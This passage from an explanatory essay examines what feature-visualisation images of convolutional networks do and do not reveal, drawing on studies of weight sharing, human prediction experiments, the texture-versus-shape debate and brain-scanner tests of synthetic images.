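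Neither architecture nor training alone determines the number of copies. Training can make extra copies increase the network's response even where weights are not shared, as in CaffeNet, but the objective must reward those copies and the updates must produce them. Evidence from transformers suggests that sharing weights across an image matters more for repetition than using convolutional layers as such, but no comparison described so far isolates the effect of sharing.

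A controlled experiment would compare dreams from the same noise images in two versions of one network. One version would share each filter across positions, and the other would have the same layers and receptive fields but separate weights at each position. The experiment would test each version with random weights, weights trained on photographs, and weights trained on the same photographs with random labels. The objective, step rule and pixel limits would stay the same. The program would also have to rescale the gradients so that weak responses in the random networks did not stop the optimisation early, as they may have done in the first texture experiment.

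One obstacle to the experiment is the number of weights. Without weight sharing, the second convolutional layer of VGG-19 alone would need about 1.85 billion weights for an image 224 pixels wide, but about 38 million for an image 32 pixels wide, so the experiment is practical with small photographs.

Researchers could measure regular repetition by comparing each finished image with shifted copies of itself, and looser repetition by counting the separate places that strongly excite the chosen channel. If shared filters are enough to cause repetition, then of the two untrained networks, only the one with shared filters should produce repeats. If training on photographs can replace sharing, the trained network without shared filters should also produce scattered copies, mostly in places where the training photographs often showed the object.

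## Whether the patterns show how a network reads photographs

A dream only shows a pattern that excites a detector strongly, usually more strongly than any photograph does. The detector may rely on something else in photographs, so a dream full of eyes does not show that the network recognises dogs by their eyes.

The same problem arises with photographs alone. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) recorded the "Siberian husky" score that ResNet18, a small convolutional network, gave to each ImageNet validation photograph. Photographs of several dogs together, which belong to the class "dogsled", scored extremely high, and photographs with snowy backgrounds also scored high. Someone who saw only the top photographs might conclude that this output detects sled teams, although it was trained to recognize a single breed.

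The example also supports part of the inference. Like GoogLeNet, ResNet18 averages its final responses over all positions, so a second dog can raise the score in a photograph as it can in a dream. Dogsled photographs also tend to contain snow and harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dogs. But if extra dogs do raise the score in photographs, a crowded dream correctly shows that effect. It doesn't show that the network needs several dogs to recognise a husky.

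### Comparing the activity inside the network

If a dreamed image of a cat shows what a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, generated ten images for each class output using the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

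They then compared pairs of images in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers. For each pair, they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of responses, which is 1 if both images put the neurons in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Let the average correlation in a layer be

- a for two photographs of the same class
- b for two photographs of different classes
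- c for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class.

The normalised similarity is (c − b) / (a − b). It equals 1 if a synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as another photographed cat does, and 0 if it resembles it only as closely as a photographed pizza does.

The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Low similarity in the earliest layers would not matter much, since an informative drawing of a cat can have different edges and colours from a photograph. But the low values continued into middle layers, some of which respond to parts of objects.

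Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how networks process photographs. At the least, a dream, like an adversarial example, can get a high class score through different processing than a photograph does. The rise in the layers near the end is weaker evidence that the network treats dreams like photographs than it looks, because the program chose each image to excite an output just after those layers.

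However, the comparison may exaggerate the difference because it matches responses position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 responses, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions. A photograph with one cat in the middle and a dream with twenty cat faces could activate the same channels in different places and still have a low correlation. Part of the gap could come from this repetition, and averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how large that part is.

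The test also covers only class outputs, so it provides little evidence about dreams made from channels in the middle of a network. In a separate experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about other images

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. Suppose a user knows a unit's highest and lowest responses, f_max and f_min, and which images produce them. The user then tries to predict the unit's response f(x) to a new photograph x.

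Guessing halfway between the two values is off by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. There is also no method guaranteed to tell whether the new response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The images that a detector responds to most and least are not enough to predict its response to other images. Suppose two detectors each take a single pixel as input and respond with 0 to black and 1 to white. One stays near 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the other rises to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly lighter than black. For a mid-grey pixel, their responses are close to 0 and 1, so any single prediction is off by at least about 0.5 for one of them.

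On the ring of eight pixels, the shared filter [1, 0, −1] has power 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 at frequencies 0 to 4, and the shared filter [½, 0, −1, 0, ½] has power 0, 1, 4, 1, 0. Both ignore uniform and alternating rings, and the same period-four wave is the best input for both, with the same score, so even a perfect dream would not show which filter produced it. But the first filter has twice the power of the second at frequencies 1 and 3, so the two would respond differently to most photographs, which contain many frequencies.

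Knowing more about the function rarely helps. The theorem still holds if the user knows that the function is piecewise linear, as in a network with rectification, or that it only rises or only falls. A guarantee is possible if the user knows that the function is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input, and a partial guarantee is possible if the user knows that it changes slowly enough. These exceptions are little help with a deep network that takes thousands of pixels as input.

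These worst-case results show that a misleading function with the same extremes exists. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training tends to produce one, since answering that would require knowing which functions training on real photographs usually produces. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but dreams could still be informative about most detectors in practice. Their argument also applies to collections of top photographs, which show only one end of a detector's range.

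### How well people predict responses from dreams

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much dreams help people judge which photographs excite a channel. Participants saw two photographs, one that excited a GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. As a guide, they also saw nine example images that excited the channel strongly and nine that excited it weakly. The examples were either synthetic images or other photographs from ImageNet.

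In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic examples. Dreams evidently contain information about how a channel responds to photographs, but a handful of photographs contains more.

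A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between participants who knew about convolutional networks and those who did not. With a single strongly exciting example, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With all eighteen examples, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

Asking questions about photographs could give photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural images. Their reply is right if the aim is to learn how a network processes photographs.

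Dreams might still be better at showing what causes a response, since gradient ascent adds only what raises it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide, about 40% of the width of the image. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the response most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

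Fifty people recruited online did the task in each of five conditions. They were 67% accurate with synthetic examples and 60% accurate with no examples. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Picking the copy in which the square hid less of the main object would have given 63%. The synthetic images therefore had no measurable advantage over photographs on a task that should have suited them. However, a square that large can hide a dog's eyes, snout and fur together, so knowing which of them matters helps little with the task.

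The same group also repeated the original task online with 260 people:

| Experiment | Synthetic examples | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat | 65% | 84% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the comparison to nine networks in a much larger follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful than those from an ordinary one, but photographs were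 still far better.

They then made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50. Participants had to choose between photographs sampled from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, instead of the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples and also fell sharply with photographs. The responses tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the strongest photographs formed a separate group. People had apparently learned something about the extremes and much less about the rest of the range, as we would expect from the theory.

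Geirhos and colleagues used results from this kind of experiment to test whether dreams are more informative about simpler detectors. For each of 84 GoogLeNet units, they started gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that activated the unit most and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. Units whose gradients changed direction less, especially early in the ascent, tended to be easier for people to interpret. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and they call the evidence preliminary.

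Using photographs to interpret a feature can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues point out that when researchers keep every photograph above some level of response, many are only just above it. A small change to that level can then change many of the examples and what the feature appears to mean.

None of these experiments varied the number of motifs in a dream, so they can't show whether repetition itself misleads people. Fel and colleagues suspect that it can, because repeated patterns may make an image harder to read or encourage viewers to find what they expected. A direct test would show some participants dreams with many motifs and others dreams of the same channel with only one.

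### The case for a texture bias

The repeating patterns seem to fit a well-known claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture more than by shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made this claim in 2019, based on what they called a cue-conflict test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and disputes its conclusion.

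Each picture in the test combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. When a network or a person named the picture, "boat" counted as choosing the shape and "chair" as choosing the texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the texture, while people tended to choose the shape.

In the same year, Brendel and Bethge introduced BagNets, which are convolutional networks that can use only small patches of an image. A BagNet computes how strongly each patch p supports a class and adds up the results:

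s = Σ e[p].

The sum ignores how the patches are arranged, much as counting the words in a document ignores their order. BagNets still classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. Local evidence is therefore enough to classify many photographs, although this doesn't prove that an ordinary network uses nothing else.

A BagNet's class score has the same form as the channel objective, so extra copies of a pattern can raise it too. If ordinary networks worked similarly, their dreams should fill with repeated pieces of objects. Dreams do look like this, and some researchers even claim that every filter extracts a texture.

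### The objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the test pictures favoured texture for the networks and shape for the people:

- The texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, so an answer of "chair" could have come from recognising part of a chair.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object. Because a convolutional network combines evidence from many positions, this gave the texture class more support.
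- People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

The pieces of outline are a predictable result of how the researchers made the pictures. They used style transfer, which grew out of the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. It matches the Gram matrices of a trained network. If a deep channel detects chair legs, matching that channel's entries in the matrices can bring chair legs into the picture. "Texture" in this sense means whatever a network detects regardless of position, including small shapes.

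Burgert and colleagues also object to tests that force a network to choose between two conflicting cues. The network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

### Removing one cue at a time

They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and altered each photograph in four ways. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

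Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked a category by name. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
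| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but only 28% when small squares of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and have no inherent bias towards texture.

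The case against an inherent bias is strong. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The training images also matter, since ResNet50 networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended much more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

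The case that networks rely more on local shape than on texture is less secure, because the alterations were not equally severe. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Still, other ways of weakening each cue gave similar results, and when the researchers weakened two cues at once, networks did best with shape left, worse with texture and very badly with colour.

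Part of the original claim still holds, because the basic ResNet50 depended more on texture than people did. It lost about 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost only 2%. The network also lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from the 3 by 3 shuffle, although local shape mattered more to it than either texture or overall shape.

### Why a repeating dream fits both readings

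A simple example shows why dreams can't settle this dispute. Suppose that an image is a row of twelve marks, each of them A, B, C or D. A texture detector gives its highest score when all four marks are equally common, whatever their order. A local-shape detector counts how often the complete sequence ABCD appears. The row

ABCDABCDABCD

gets the highest possible score from both. A program that maximised either score could produce it, and the result would not show which detector it came from.

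Cutting the row into pairs of marks and shuffling the pairs lowers the number of complete sequences from 3 to an average of 1.5. The texture score doesn't change, because each mark is as common as before. Shuffling pieces of four marks changes neither score, because each piece contains a complete sequence.

Similarly, a field of eyes could come from a detector that responds to complete eyes, or from one that responds to dark spots and fur in any arrangement.

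Researchers could apply the shuffling test to the dreams by cutting a finished dream into squares smaller than its motifs, shuffling them, and measuring the channel's response again. If the response hardly changed, the channel would be detecting something like a texture. If it fell sharply, the shape of the motif would probably matter, though the false edges between squares could also lower the response. Smoothing both the shuffled and unshuffled dreams along the cut lines would help control for these edges.

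### Dreams that drive the human brain

Some synthetic images capture features that people's brains also respond to. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used a network to design images meant to activate particular parts of the human visual cortex, then showed them to people in a brain scanner.

They began with scans of six people watching two hours of film clips. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, here about three millimetres wide. Shinkle and Lescroart ran the same clips through Inception v3 and reduced its responses in 21 layers to about 78,000 numbers per frame. For each voxel, they fitted a set of weights β that predicted its activity:

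predicted response = β · a(x),

where a(x) is the list of network responses to the image x. This prediction can serve as the objective for activation maximisation. To bring out what was distinctive about a brain region, they first subtracted the average weights of the five regions they were studying. The program then adjusted the image for 2,500 steps, with the Fourier method and small random crops and rotations.

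The starting image for whole regions was uniform grey, according to the paper's supplement. This is consistent with the argument that an idealised convolutional network leaves a uniform image uniform, because β can weight the same feature differently at different positions.

The images matched what neuroscientists already knew about the regions. Those for face-selective regions contained eyes and other parts of faces, and those for scene-selective regions contained things like buildings and streets. In each of the two people scanned, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region, a face area, for the other.

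Shinkle and Lescroart then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The targeted response was significantly stronger in three regions: an early visual area called V3, an area selective for bodies and the face area. The images therefore captured something that different people's brains share.

This is better evidence of shared features than a resemblance judged by eye, because the images measurably affected the brain regions they were meant to excite. However, the samples were small, and the method selects for agreement because the fitted weights favour network responses that track brain activity. The results are therefore weak evidence about other patterns that excite the network, such as fine adversarial noise.

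The images also suggest that adding up responses over positions can spread a pattern across an image when the target is a brain. Images for single voxels in V2, another early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that the voxel responds to. Images for V3 as a whole, where the objective averaged over many voxels, had high-contrast patterns across the visual field. Because V2 and V3 are different areas, this is only a rough parallel to the neuron and channel objectives.

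The scanner results do not show that the brain responds more strongly to repeated motifs, because Shinkle and Lescroart compared images made for different brain regions without varying the number of motifs. An image made for the face area could have produced the stronger response even with a single pair of eyes.
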